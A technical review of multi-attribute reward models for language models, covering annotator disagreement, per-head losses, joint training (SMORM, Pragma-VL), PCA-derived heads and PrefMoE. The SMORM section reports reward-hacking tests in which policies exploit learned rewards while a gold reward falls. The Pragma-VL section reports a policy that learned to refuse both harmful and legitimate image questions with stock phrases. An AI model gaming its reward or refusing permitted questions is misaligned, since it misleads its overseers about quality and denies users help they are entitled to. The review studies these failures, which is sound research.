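| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
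| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Whether to refuse on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |

The researchers found that tastes and unclear prompts influenced more than three-quarters of the disagreements, although the samples were small and they agreed only moderately on the causes (κ of about 0.6). Much of what a filter removes as noise therefore reflects real differences in what people want.

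Attribute labels can resolve some of these disputes. Two people may agree that a response is long but disagree about whether that is good, so a verbosity head could learn from both. The labels don't resolve disputes over ambiguous prompts, because a response that is correct on one reading may be wrong on another. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a reward model on every annotator's judgment to predict a distribution of scores. Its AUROC for telling disputed pairs from undisputed ones was 0.16 higher than that of standard reward models, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

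### Attributes that move together

The larger problem is that attribute labels often carry much of the same information. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between helpfulness and correctness is 0.943, so one rating accounts for about 89% of the variation in the other (0.943² ≈ 0.89).

Even the remaining 11% may be mostly noise. If κ = 0.79 is treated as the reliability of one annotator, the reliability of a three-person average is 3 × 0.79 / (1 + 2 × 0.79) ≈ 0.92. So if helpfulness and correctness were the same quality, and three annotators rated it twice with independent errors, the two averages would correlate at only about 0.92, less than the published figure. The errors weren't independent, because the same people gave both ratings and their impression of one quality can affect their rating of the other. The labels therefore offer little evidence that annotators were judging two different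 things.

A head trained on such labels learns almost nothing that the other head doesn't. If two heads on the same backbone have identical labels, the same weights are best for both. Suppose every accurate medical answer in the training data also states the maximum dose, and every inaccurate one omits it. A correctness head and a safety head could then learn the same weights and give painkiller response A the same score, although A is accurate and unsafe. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. The heads need examples of answers that are accurate but unsafe, or safe but inaccurate.

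In HelpSteer2, verbosity has a correlation of only 0.060 with helpfulness. Wang and colleagues argue that rating verbosity separately helps a reward model avoid mistaking length for quality. But annotators agreed much less on verbosity and complexity than on correctness, so the most distinct labels are among the least reliable.

Correlations also change with the models that generate the responses. In the original HelpSteer dataset, from 2023, the correlation with helpfulness was 0.853 for correctness and 0.635 for coherence. Stronger models generated HelpSteer2's responses, and nearly all of them were coherent. Coherence was therefore less useful for telling which response was better, and correctness mattered more.

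PKU-SafeRLHF is designed to label helpfulness and safety separately. Most of its prompts are harmful requests, and under its guidelines, annotators judge helpfulness without regard to safety. If two responses give equally complete instructions for stealing corporate secrets, the more concise one counts as more helpful. A head trained on these labels learns an unusually narrow meaning of "helpful", which makes sense only alongside a safety score. The 19 harm categories are also fairly distinct. Most pairs have low or negative correlations, though economic crime and white-collar crime have a correlation of 0.55.

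### Newer datasets

Nvidia has since moved away from attribute ratings. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *HelpSteer3* that fixed attributes may not be informative enough, because a low correctness rating doesn't show where the mistake is in a response thousands of words long. For the HelpSteer3 dataset, more than 7,000 annotators wrote comments of two to ten sentences on the strengths and faults of responses, and other annotators used the comments to edit some of the responses. The dataset has 14,461 edited responses and comments on 81,642 responses.

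HelpSteer3-Preference uses the same prompts and responses, but asks for one graded overall choice and a short written reason. Over 6,400 people, including specialists in science, programming and 13 languages other than English, labelled its 40,476 pairs. Agreement between labellers (kappa) was 0.890 after filtering. This shows that careful selection and filtering can produce consistent overall judgments without dividing them into separate labels, but the written reasons would need further processing before they could be used to train separate heads.

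Researchers still use older attribute labels. *GD$^2$PO* (2026), a method for training a policy on conflicting rewards, uses separate helpfulness and safety models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. HelpSteer2 has no safety ratings, UltraFeedback deliberately added no safety-focused conversations, and PKU-SafeRLHF has no separate correctness label. A developer who wants heads for both correctness and safety must therefore collect new labels or combine datasets in which most responses have only one of the two labels.

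## Training the heads on a shared network

Each reward head has its own loss, and training minimizes the sum of these losses. The right loss for a head depends on the kind of label it is trained on, and the choice of loss determines what the head's score means.

### A loss for each kind of label

Ratings such as HelpSteer2's suit regression, in which each head predicts the rating itself. The loss is the squared error:

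loss_k = (w_k · f(x, y) − s_k)²

Here s_k is the annotators' rating for attribute k. If they gave painkiller response A a 3 for correctness and the head predicts 2.3, the loss is 0.49. Unlike a score trained on choices, this score has a fixed zero because the head predicts ratings on the annotators' scale. Scores for different attributes still aren't interchangeable, since a 3 for verbosity isn't worth the same as a 3 for correctness.

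*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared regression on HelpSteer2's ratings with Bradley-Terry training on choices between the same responses. Regression did much better across many base models, although earlier work with models of about 70 billion parameters had found little difference. Bradley-Terry training had fewer pairs to learn from because it excludes ties.

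Another option is to treat each rating level as a category. Zhang, Jiang and Yang (2025), in *MOSLIM*, built a reward model with heads for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, each of which outputs a probability for every level. The loss is cross-entropy:

loss_k = −log p_k(true level)

If the true level is 5 and the head gives it a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.51. Such a head can represent divided opinion by putting half its probability on level 1 and half on level 5, whereas regression would predict 3. But the loss doesn't depend on the order of the levels, so when the true level is 5, it is the same whether the remaining probability is on 4 or 1. Under squared error, the loss for predicting 1 is 16 times the loss for predicting 4.

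The researchers trained on UltraFeedback's helpfulness and honesty scores and on UltraSafety, a set of 3,000 annotated harmful instructions. They varied the number of levels into which they divided the same scores. The last column gives the helpfulness of a policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter reward model, measured on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot conversation.

| Levels for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness | Accuracy on levels, 7B reward model | Accuracy on levels, 72B reward model | Policy's helpfulness |
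|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2 | 91.7% | 96.5% | 3.54 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 66.0% | 72.2% | 3.36 |
| 3, 3, 2 | 47.3% | 54.9% | 3.28 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 29.1% | 38.2% | 3.14 |

Some of the fall in accuracy was unavoidable, because guessing gets harder as levels multiply.

To train the policy, the researchers put the desired levels in the prompt, for example with a tag that sets helpfulness to 5. They took each head's output for the requested level, subtracted its running average, divided by its standard deviation, and averaged the results across attributes. An output of 0.6, with an average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, becomes 1.5. This normalization puts attributes with different numbers of levels on a common scale.

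With five levels, the policy scored 3.14 for helpfulness, compared with 2.00 for a policy trained on a weighted sum of separate reward models and 2.99 for the best alternative, which used supervised training alone. In another version of the policy, raising the requested helpfulness from 1 to 5 raised the measured score from 2.5 to 3.8. Requesting more harmlessness raised the harmlessness score only from 0.72 to 0.77. So a reward model that identified the exact level 29% of the time could still steer a policy, at least on helpfulness and honesty. However, *MOSLIM* doesn't compare its method with regression heads or a single head, so its results don't show that classifying levels or using several heads was an improvement.

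When annotators compare responses on a single attribute, that attribute's head is trained with a Bradley-Terry loss, and the preferred response can differ between heads. Suppose annotators find response A in the earlier painkiller example more correct but B safer and briefer. The correctness head scores A higher by 1.2, for a loss of 0.26. The safety head scores B higher by 1.3, for a loss of 0.24, and the brevity head scores B higher by 1.0, for a loss of 0.31. The total loss is 0.82.

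Two responses can differ overall and still be equally safe, so separate heads need a way to learn from ties. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a method for training video generators, uses a version of the Bradley-Terry model that adds a tie as a third outcome. In the standard formula, the chance that A wins is σ(r_A − r_B − log k), the chance that B wins is the same with the scores swapped, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The paper sets k = 5, so when the two scores are equal, each response has a 1/6 chance of winning and the chance of a tie is 4/6. Training on a tied pair therefore moves the two scores closer together.

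### Missing labels and loss weights

When a developer combines datasets that label different attributes, the usual way to handle the gaps is a mask, m_k, which is 1 if a response has a label for attribute k and 0 if it doesn't:

total loss = Σ λ_k m_k loss_k

A mask leaves missing labels out of the loss, so a response without a safety label has no effect on the safety head. On a scale from 0 to 4, filling the gap with a zero would teach the head that every unlabelled response is unsafe. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) used a mask in *Diffusion Reward Models* to train on 569,000 examples covering 19 attributes, with only some of the attributes labelled in each. They also divided each example's loss by its number of labels, so that an example with ten labels didn't count ten times as much as an example with one.

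A mask doesn't make up for missing labels. If every safety label comes from a harmful request and every correctness label comes from an ordinary question, the safety head's score for painkiller response A is extrapolated from very different prompts.

The number λ_k sets how much head k's loss counts in training. It is separate from a_k, the weight later given to the head's score in the reward. A large dataset can have the same effect as a large λ_k because its examples fill most of each training batch. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) suggests drawing similar numbers of examples for each objective or adjusting the loss weights. In that paper, the heads are attached to the model that writes the responses, but their gradients still add up in the shared backbone.

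### Frozen and trained backbones

A developer can freeze the backbone and train only the heads. This takes little compute because the backbone processes each response only once. It also makes the heads independent, because each linear head's loss depends only on its own weights. Changing λ_k therefore doesn't change the best solution, and one head's labels can't help or harm another head. With the backbone frozen, attribute labels can't improve the features, and improving them was one of the few ways that several heads could produce a better policy than one.

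*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports how much freezing the backbone lowers accuracy. With 400,000 training comparisons, a single head on a 2-billion-parameter language model reached 63.8% accuracy on held-out comparisons when the backbone was frozen and 72.1% when it was trained. With 40,000 training comparisons, the gap was smaller, at 63.9% against 68.8%.

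Freezing the backbone hurts performance less if it has already been trained on preferences. ArmoRM, a 2024 reward model with 19 attribute heads, uses the frozen backbone of FsfairX, an earlier single-head reward model. Wang and colleagues put a diffusion head on the same backbone. This small network starts from random noise and refines it into a set of scores. It does this 32 times for each response, and the average is the reward. They trained one version on ArmoRM's data to predict 19 attributes, and another on 273,000 pairwise choices to predict a single score.

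| Head on FsfairX's backbone | Average over five benchmarks (six scores) |
|---|---|
| Original single head | 64.3 |
| ArmoRM's 19 attribute heads | 62.3 |
| Diffusion head, 19 attributes | 66.2 |
| Diffusion head, one score | 65.8 |

ArmoRM's heads did worse than the single head they replaced. The diffusion head did better, but it did almost as well with one score as with 19, which suggests that the more powerful head mattered more than the number of attributes. The training data differed, so this is only a rough comparison. Without one benchmark, the 19-attribute version's lead over the original head also shrinks from 1.9 points to 0.8. When Wang and colleagues trained policies on three of these rewards, the MT-Bench scores were in the same order: 71.5 with ArmoRM, 73.6 with the original head and 74.8 with the 19-attribute diffusion head.

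### When gradients conflict

If the backbone is trainable, each head's loss has a gradient that determines how the shared weights should change. Suppose the backbone has two weights, and the correctness loss calls for a change of (2, 1) while the safety loss calls for (−1, 1). They agree about the second weight and disagree about the first. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) defines gradients as conflicting when their cosine similarity is negative, meaning that they point more than 90 degrees apart. Its method, PCGrad, removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other:

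g_i ← g_i − (g_i · g_j / ‖g_j‖²) g_j

In the example, (2, 1) becomes (1.5, 1.5) and (−1, 1) becomes (−0.6, 1.2). The combined update is (0.9, 2.7) instead of (1, 2). Gradients that don't conflict stay as they are.

Reward heads for opposed attributes can share a network without conflict. For example, if a verbosity head and a brevity head have exactly opposite ratings and opposite weights, their squared errors push the shared features in the same direction, because the features that predict verbosity also predict brevity. Conflicts are more likely when heads depend on different information and the backbone has too little capacity to represent both.

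A policy has less room than reward heads to avoid conflicting gradients, because it can't make one response both long and short. Even so, conflicts may be uncommon in policy training. *ORPG* (2026) tracked the gradients for usefulness and harmlessness while training a policy. On average, they agreed for most of training and conflicted only late. Resolving the conflicts raised the final usefulness reward from 1.492 to 1.522 and left harmlessness almost unchanged. If that result holds more widely, gradient conflict is probably not the main obstacle to training reward heads, though policy gradients alone can't establish this.

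### SMORM: an overall head and attribute heads together

Zhang, Liu and their colleagues designed SMORM to find out whether attribute ratings can improve an ordinary overall score. Their model has one Bradley-Terry head for overall preference and several regression heads for attributes, all on one trained backbone:

loss = −log σ(w_S · (f_chosen − f_rejected)) + Σ_k (w_k · f − s_k)²

The comparisons and the ratings can come from different datasets. After training, the reward can be the overall head's score, the mean of the attribute heads' scores, or an average of the two.

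The overall head was tested on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. One training set had 40,000 comparisons plus HelpSteer2's ratings, and a larger one had 400,000 comparisons plus UltraFeedback's ratings.

| Base model and comparisons | Single head | Best single-head alternative | SMORM's overall head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, 400,000 | 68.2 | 71.5 | 72.8 |
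| 2B, 40,000 | 64.2 | 69.5 | 71.0 |
| 7B, 400,000 | 76.3 | 79.5 | 79.8 |
| 7B, 40,000 | 68.5 | 76.4 | 77.8 |

The best alternative in every row was GRM, a single-head method that also trains the reward model to keep generating text. SMORM scored 0.3 to 1.5 points higher than GRM, a much smaller lead than it had over the plain baseline. Zhang and colleagues copied the single-head results from the paper that introduced GRM, and none of those models were trained on the attribute ratings. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of joint training with that of about 20,000 extra rated responses, or 240,000 in the larger set.

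More than half of the 2B model's gain with 40,000 comparisons came from RewardBench's safety category, where the score rose from 66.2 to 81.1. This is surprising because HelpSteer2 has no safety ratings. Better general features could explain the safety gain. But the other single-head methods ranged from 53.8 to 72.5 on safety with the same comparisons, so this category may be sensitive to small changes in training.

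One experiment compared the two approaches on closer to equal data. The researchers combined UltraFeedback's attribute scores into overall winners, trained a single-head 3B model on the winners, and trained SMORM on both the winners and the original scores. SMORM's overall head averaged 56.4, compared with 52.9 for the single-head model. Nearly all of the gain was in reasoning, where accuracy rose from 36.7, which is below chance, to 49.6, which is about chance. This supports the idea that the attribute scores contain information that the winners don't, but a model this weak is a poor test of it.

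The attribute heads gained more from joint training than the overall head did. When the attribute heads were trained on HelpSteer2 alone, their mean scored 55.8 on RewardBench in the 2B model and 66.0 in the 7B model. Joint training with 40,000 comparisons raised these scores to 65.4 and 79.9. RewardBench tests overall rankings, so these gains don't show that the correctness head became better at judging correctness.

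Part of the gain came from reducing noise in the style heads' scores. On test pairs in which both responses have the same style but differ in substance, the complexity and verbosity heads should give nearly equal scores. Heads trained on HelpSteer2 alone often didn't, and the error could outweigh a real difference in helpfulness. Joint training cut the variance of the difference in complexity scores from 1.29 to 0.11 and raised the average difference in helpfulness scores from 0.08 to 0.43.

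Zhang and colleagues also compared their attribute heads, weighted by a gating network, with larger models. Their 7B version averaged 89.0 on RewardBench, just above the 88.8 of a 70B model trained on HelpSteer2, but it was also trained on 40,000 comparisons. Their 8B version matched ArmoRM at 90.4 with far less attribute data. Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B averaged 92.0. Zhang and colleagues' comparison table lists its average as 93.7, which is its reasoning score, because the row is shifted by one column.

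### SMORM's reward-hacking tests

A reward model can rank fixed responses well and still fail once a policy exploits it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training a 2B policy with PPO on 20,000 prompts and scoring its responses with a gold reward, a 7B preference model trained on a much larger set of comparisons. They set the drift penalty β to zero, which made reward hacking easier but also means that the policies may have drifted by different amounts.

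They also ran best-of-n sampling, with n from 1 to 405. The drift from picking the best of n responses is approximately log n − (n − 1)/n, so it rose from 0 to about 5.

In one set of tests, the reward model's training data and the policy's prompts came from the same source. With a single-head reward, the gold reward rose slowly under PPO and then fell, while the learned reward kept rising. With GRM, the gold reward rose quickly before falling, and with SMORM it rose throughout.

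The harder tests used prompts from a different source. For these tests, the researchers kept only the HelpSteer2 responses already among the comparisons, so SMORM had extra labels but no extra text. They also trained an overall model and an attribute model separately on the same two kinds of label and combined their scores. All the reward models in this comparison had 2 billion parameters.

| Reward | Gold reward under PPO | Gold reward under best-of-n |
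|---|---|---|
| GRM | Rose | Fell as drift increased |
| ODIN, with heads for quality and length | Fell | Rose modestly |
| Separate overall and attribute models, combined | Rose steadily | Below the single-head baseline |
| SMORM, overall head only | Among the two highest | Among the two highest |
| SMORM, overall and attribute heads | Among the two highest | Among the two highest |

The separate models also had the attribute ratings, so their poor best-of-n result suggests that SMORM gained from the shared backbone and not only from the extra labels. With 7B reward models, the single head and GRM showed no clear reward hacking on the unfamiliar prompts, but SMORM still achieved a higher gold reward.

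SMORM's overall head did about as well alone as in combination with the attribute heads, so the gain comes from the shared features. After training, a developer could delete the attribute heads and keep an ordinary single-head reward model with almost no loss in performance. The experiment is good evidence that attribute labels help train the reward model, but it gives no reason to keep several scores when training the policy.

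GPT-4o's judgments agreed with the gold reward. On 500 prompts, GPT-4o preferred the policy trained on SMORM's overall head to the one trained on a single-head reward in 75.7% of cases with the smaller training set and 71.3% with the larger. Against the policy trained with GRM, the figures were 69.5% and 65.7%.

The researchers also scored the policies' responses with SMORM's attribute heads. Training on the single-head reward raised only the complexity and verbosity scores, while training on SMORM raised all five. The single-head result fits the familiar pattern in which a policy learns to write longer answers instead of better ones, but SMORM's heads are not an independent measure of a policy trained on SMORM.

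### Pragma-VL: a head for the weighted score

SMORM's overall head learns from people's judgments. In *Pragma-VL*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a head to predict a weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness, with weights that depend on the question. They studied models that answer questions about images, where the picture can make a harmless question dangerous.

GPT-4o made all the labels. Six models answered each question, and GPT-4o scored every answer from −2 to 2 for helpfulness and for harmlessness. It also chose one of five pairs of weights for the question, from (1, 0) for a harmless question to (0, 1) for a clearly dangerous request. It did this five times, and the researchers took the most common scores. They then shifted the weights by a partly random amount that depended on how much the scores varied between rounds. The full dataset has 122,961 items, of which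 70,385 concern safety. The researchers trained the reward model on a selection of 7,853 preference pairs and 13,802 scored answers.

If an answer scores (2, −2) for helpfulness and harmlessness and a refusal scores (−1, 1), the answer ranks higher under weights of (1, 0), by 2 to −1, and the refusal ranks higher under weights of (0, 1), by 1 to −2. A reward model therefore has to set the weights according to the question and image.

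The researchers compared three designs on the same 7B backbone and the same examples:

- **Single:** one head predicts the weighted score.
- **Sequential:** two heads learn helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers then freeze them, along with the backbone, and train a small network to turn the two scores into a weighted score.
- **Parallel:** three heads learn helpfulness, harmlessness and the weighted score at the same time. A Bradley-Terry loss trains the weighted head, and squared error trains all three.

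The parallel model's third head predicts the weighted score directly from the features, so the weighting is implicit. The model doesn't take weights as input at test time or output them, so a developer can't inspect the weights or make the model stricter about safety without retraining it.

| Design | Helpfulness accuracy | Harmlessness accuracy | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | – | – | 79.1% |
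| Sequential | 92.6% | 87.9% | 85.5% |
| Parallel | 94.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

These figures cover only pairs whose labelled scores differ by at least 2, and they measure agreement with GPT-4o, not with people. Neither alternative had the same information as the parallel model. The sequential design's final network receives the two scores without the question, so it always ranks (2, −2) and (−1, 1) the same way, even though the right ranking depends on the question. The single head receives the question but was not trained on the separate helpfulness and harmlessness scores. The parallel model's policy reward also comes from one head, and the single head's result is consistent with SMORM's finding that extra labels improve the features.

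Wen and colleagues then trained policies with GRPO. The first two columns of results give win rates against the starting model on BeaverTails-V, a safety benchmark, again with GPT-4o as the judge. The other columns come from SIUO, which tests models on images and text that are safe separately but harmful together.

| Reward | Helpfulness wins | Harmlessness wins | Safe on SIUO | Useful on SIUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
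| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 38.8% | 92.2% |
| Single | 13.9% | 29.1% | 41.9% | 46.7% |
| Sequential | 51.4% | 52.6% | 39.2% | 95.8% |
| Parallel | 62.7% | 67.9% | 63.5% | 95.2% |

The policy trained on the single head learned to refuse both harmful and legitimate questions with the same stock phrases. This is reward hacking, but it looks more like a failure of this reward model than of single heads in general, since people have trained useful chatbots with many other single-head reward models. To guard against such behaviour, the researchers had replaced some rejected answers in the training pairs with formulaic outputs from a single-head model. The paper gives the share replaced as 10% in one place and 15% in another.

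The policy in the parallel row may also have started GRPO with an advantage. Its figures are identical to those for the complete Pragma-VL method, which includes supervised training in recognising visual risks before GRPO. That supervised training alone raised SIUO safety to 48.8%, well above the sequential policy's final 39.2%. Either the sequential policy skipped this stage or GRPO undid its benefit. A parallel policy without the supervised stage still reached 59.9% on SIUO, with win rates of 58.5% and 65.1%, so the supervised stage can't be the only reason for the difference.

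The complete method also beat DPO, which had win rates of 48.1% for helpfulness and 60.0% for harmlessness on the same data. General ability stayed about the same, with accuracy going from 88.5% to 89.1% on ScienceQA and from 67.8% to 67.2% on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images.

### What the theorems prove

Both papers offer mathematical reasons to expect joint training to work. One of SMORM's theorems says that a high overall score guarantees a minimum average attribute score:

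r_m ≥ c · r_s − ε

Here r_s is the overall head's score, r_m is the mean of the attribute heads' scores, and c and ε are constants. The theorem assumes that features are limited in size and vary in every direction, and that attributes are positively correlated with overall preference. This last condition means that the α_k add up to zero or more, where α_k is the average amount by which attribute head k scores chosen responses above rejected ones.

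The condition depends only on the sum of the α values, so it can hold even when α is negative for one attribute. If α is 1.2 for correctness and −0.4 for safety, the sum is 0.8 and the theorem applies, but a policy could raise its overall score by becoming less safe. If the sum is zero or negative, the theorem guarantees only that r_m is at least −ε, however high the overall score is.

The guarantee can be empty even when the condition holds, because nothing limits the size of ε. With c = 0.5 and ε = 1, two responses with overall scores of 2.0 and 0.5 are guaranteed attribute averages of at least 0 and −0.75, so the second could still have the higher average. The proof also works for any fixed set of features, including those of a frozen backbone with heads trained separately, so it can't explain why sharing a trained backbone helps.

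SMORM's other theorem does address sharing. It uses Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data determine a model's weights. Adding attribute labels can only add information:

I_joint = I_overall + Σ_k I_k

More information reduces the variance of the estimated weights, which, according to the theorem, lowers the expected squared error for every head. The argument assumes a very large dataset, independent errors in the labels, and a single setting of the backbone that is right for all the heads. It also assumes that attributes correlate positively with overall preference, but the sign matters little because the relevant term is squared in the proof. A strong negative correlation therefore adds as much information as a strong positive one, just as a brevity head and a verbosity head can share features. An attribute whose gradient is unrelated to the overall head's adds nothing to the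 quantity measured in the proof.

The other assumptions matter more. If no single backbone suits every head, joint training pulls the overall head away from its best solution. Apart from unavoidable noise, squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. An overall head trained alone might have no bias and a variance of 0.20, for an error of 0.20. Adding attribute labels might cut the variance to 0.12 but introduce a bias of 0.4, for an error of 0.16 + 0.12 = 0.28. Zhang and colleagues saw a mild version of this. When they multiplied the attribute loss by 10, SMORM's overall head did slightly worse than a single-head model, though it did better at more moderate weights.

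Label errors aren't independent either, as HelpSteer2's helpfulness and correctness ratings showed, so the theorem exaggerates how much a second, overlapping attribute adds.

The paper proves that a low squared error limits how wrong the predicted preferences can be, but lowering that limit doesn't always make the predictions more accurate. A Bradley-Terry head's scores have no fixed zero, so their squared error isn't well defined until someone chooses a zero point.

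Wen and colleagues extend the argument to claim that parallel heads always have a lower error than a single head or the sequential design. They reason that the weighted score must be positively related to both helpfulness and harmlessness because it is a weighted sum of them. That doesn't follow when the two conflict. Suppose their gradients have length 1 and a cosine similarity of −0.6, and the weights are 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.7 for harmlessness. The dot product of the weighted score's gradient and the helpfulness gradient is then 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.6 = −0.12. The weighted label also contains the errors in both scores, so the three labels don't supply independent information.

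The proof for the sequential design has a different problem. It assumes that the second stage of training moves the shared weights away from their best values for helpfulness and harmlessness, but the researchers froze those weights during that stage. The theorem therefore describes a procedure that they didn't test. A simpler explanation for the sequential model's lower accuracy is that its final network never received the question as input.

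## Learning separate heads without attribute labels

Most preference datasets record only which of two responses a person chose. Some methods try to find separate preferences in these choices by looking for patterns in how the responses differ or by using records of who made each choice.

### Decomposed Reward Models

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, start with a frozen backbone and ordinary comparisons. For each comparison, they subtract the rejected response's features from the chosen response's:

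z = f(x, y_chosen) − f(x, y_rejected)

They then run principal component analysis (PCA) on these differences. PCA finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Each direction w becomes a reward head with the score w · f. PCA doesn't determine which end of a direction is better, so they keep both w and −w. They call the result Decomposed Reward Models.

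Suppose there are two features and four comparisons, with feature differences of (4, 3), (−4, −3), (−1.5, 2) and (1.5, −2). The first two lie along (0.8, 0.6), and the other two are shorter and lie along (−0.6, 0.8). PCA therefore returns (0.8, 0.6) as the first direction and (−0.6, 0.8) as the second. Including their negatives gives four heads.

To adapt to a new user, the method weights each head by how well it predicts a few of that user's choices:

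k_i = exp(−loss_i) / Σ_j exp(−loss_j)

Here loss_i is head i's average Bradley-Terry loss. Suppose the user makes one choice, with a feature difference of (1, 2) between the chosen and rejected responses. The first head scores the chosen response 2.0 higher, and the second scores it 1.0 higher. The choice therefore has a probability of 0.88 under the first head and 0.73 under the second, and 0.12 and 0.27 under their negatives. Dividing each probability by the total of all four gives weights of 0.44, 0.37, 0.06 and 0.13. The combined head is (0.17, 0.41), which favours the second feature, as the user's choice did.

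People's choices barely affect the directions PCA finds. If someone had picked the other response, the feature difference z would become −z, but PCA uses products of feature differences, in which the minus signs cancel. The choices matter only through the average difference, which standard PCA subtracts at the start. PCA therefore describes how the responses in a dataset differ, not which differences people like. Information about preferences comes from the new user's examples and from the backbone, which in most of the experiments was an existing reward model.

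Luo and colleagues argue that PCA and preference learning should find similar directions. They approximate the Bradley-Terry gradient for small scores and get PCA's equation, but only if a constant in the approximation is positive. The constant is actually −1/4, because 1 − σ(z) ≈ 1/2 − z/4. With that value, the equation's only solution is w = 0, so only the method's results support using it.

### Adapting to new criteria

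The researchers ran PCA on 550,000 comparisons and kept 50 directions, using each direction and its negative as heads, for 100 in total. They tested the heads on RewardBench and on five criteria from RPR, a benchmark in which the better response depends on a criterion such as humour or scientific rigour. They set the weights for each RPR criterion using five examples from the test set, and for each RewardBench category they used 15 examples.

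They compared these heads with a single head trained on the same comparisons, with "shared-base" heads that all learned overall preference, and with heads whose weights were random.

| Heads | Adapted to each category? | RPR, 2B | RPR, 8B | RewardBench, 2B | RewardBench, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single head | No | 71.4% | 84.4% | 73.3% | 87.1% |
| Shared-base heads | Yes | 72.1% | 83.2% | 74.0% | 87.3% |
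| Random heads (better version) | Yes | 84.8% | 87.5% | 78.7% | 86.8% |
| PCA heads | Yes | 90.0% | 93.1% | 81.4% | 88.5% |

With the 2B model, random heads gained 13.4 points over the single head on RPR, while PCA heads gained 18.6. Most of the improvement therefore came from having examples of the criterion, which the single head never received. A fairer baseline would have retrained the single head on the same five examples. PCA's own contribution is closer to its lead over random heads, which was 5 to 6 points on RPR and 2 to 3 on RewardBench.

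PCA also helped when the backbone was a 9B chat model that had not been trained as a reward model. Accuracy on RPR was 79.6%, compared with 74.6% for a single head and 63.0% for random heads. This is a relative improvement of 7% over the single head and 26% over random heads, although the paper reports the 26% as the improvement over the single head.

### Right angles and human reasons

Human reasons for preferring a response often overlap, so we have little reason to expect their directions to be at right angles. In the two-feature example, correctness might lie along (1, 0) and safety along (0.6, 0.8), about 53 degrees apart. PCA can't return both, because its directions are always at right angles. Prediction doesn't have to suffer, because a weighted sum of the two PCA heads can reproduce either direction. For example, (1, 0) is 0.8 times the first head minus 0.6 times the second. But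 neither PCA head would measure only correctness or only safety.

Keeping only the directions with the most variation can also discard rare but important differences. For example, if few responses omit a medicine's maximum dose, that omission contributes little to the variation, however much it matters. Luo and colleagues kept 50 of the 2B model's 2,048 directions.

Their results suggest that the heads capture real distinctions, but that each head doesn't correspond to a single reason for preferring a response. In the 2B model, one head was the most accurate of the 100 on both humour (96.4%) and user-friendliness (79.8%), and another was the most accurate on both storytelling and linguistic creativity. Choosing the best of 100 heads on the test data inflates these figures, but luck alone is very unlikely to produce 96.4% on more than 80 examples. The researchers didn't check by hand what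 each head measured.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, raises the same objection to requiring directions to be at right angles. It cites benchmarks in which PCA did worse than most alternatives at detecting concepts and steering models. *From Weights to Words* (2026) lets its preference directions overlap and uses PCA only to calculate the most variation that the same number of directions could capture.

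### PrefMoE

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains several reward heads, called experts, on people's comparisons of robot trajectories. The experts share encoders that process the robot's states and actions over time, but each expert has its own attention layers for relating states to actions, so it is much larger than a linear head.

A gating network averages the encoders' output over the trajectory and computes a weight g_k for each expert. The weights add up to 1, and the reward at each step is the weighted sum of the experts' rewards:

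r_t = Σ_k g_k r_t,k

The researchers train everything together with the Bradley-Terry loss, plus a penalty that discourages the gating network from always using the same expert:

penalty = Σ_k (average g_k − 1/K)²

The average is over a batch of trajectories. With four experts, the penalty is 0.75 if one gets all the weight and 0 if all four get equal weight on average. Without the penalty, the gating network settled on one expert within 1,000 of the 10,000 training epochs. The penalty doesn't guarantee specialisation, because it is 0 even if the gating network gives each expert a weight of 0.25 on every trajectory.

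After training the reward models, Yuan and colleagues used each one to assign rewards to recorded robot data, then trained policies on those rewards. D4RL scores run from about 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an expert. MetaWorld scores measure how often a simulated robot arm succeeds.

| Reward model | D4RL locomotion (6 tasks) | D4RL mazes (2 tasks) | MetaWorld (5 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores each step separately | 60.7 | 25.6 | 62.7% |
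| RIME-offline, which filters suspect labels | 67.3 | 30.8 | 62.5% |
| PrefMMT, the same design with one expert | 77.4 | 48.6 | 73.4% |
| PrefMoE, four experts | 83.5 | 55.0 | 74.6% |

PrefMoE and PrefMMT used the same labels, so the comparison between them is unusually well controlled. On locomotion and mazes, PrefMoE's gain is large and appears in every task. The paper gives its locomotion average as 84.3, but the six task scores average 83.5. On MetaWorld, PrefMoE did better on three tasks and worse on two, including door-opening, where it scored 74.7% to PrefMMT's 80.8%.

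Yuan and colleagues attribute the gains to experts learning different annotators' criteria. However, the gating network receives the trajectory without the annotator's identity, so PrefMoE makes the same prediction for two annotators even when they disagree about a pair of clips. Its experts can apply different criteria to different kinds of trajectory, but not to different annotators.

Extra capacity, or the averaging of four noisy estimates, could also explain the improvement. One experiment gives some support to these alternatives. When the researchers flipped an extra 30% of the labels at random, PrefMoE kept 88% of its locomotion score and PrefMMT kept 74%, even though random flips contain no second preference for an expert to learn. However, PrefMoE's lead was negligible with labels from 10 annotators and much larger with the same number of labels from 100, which fits the researchers'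 explanation. Testing a version with four equally weighted experts would help distinguish between these explanations.

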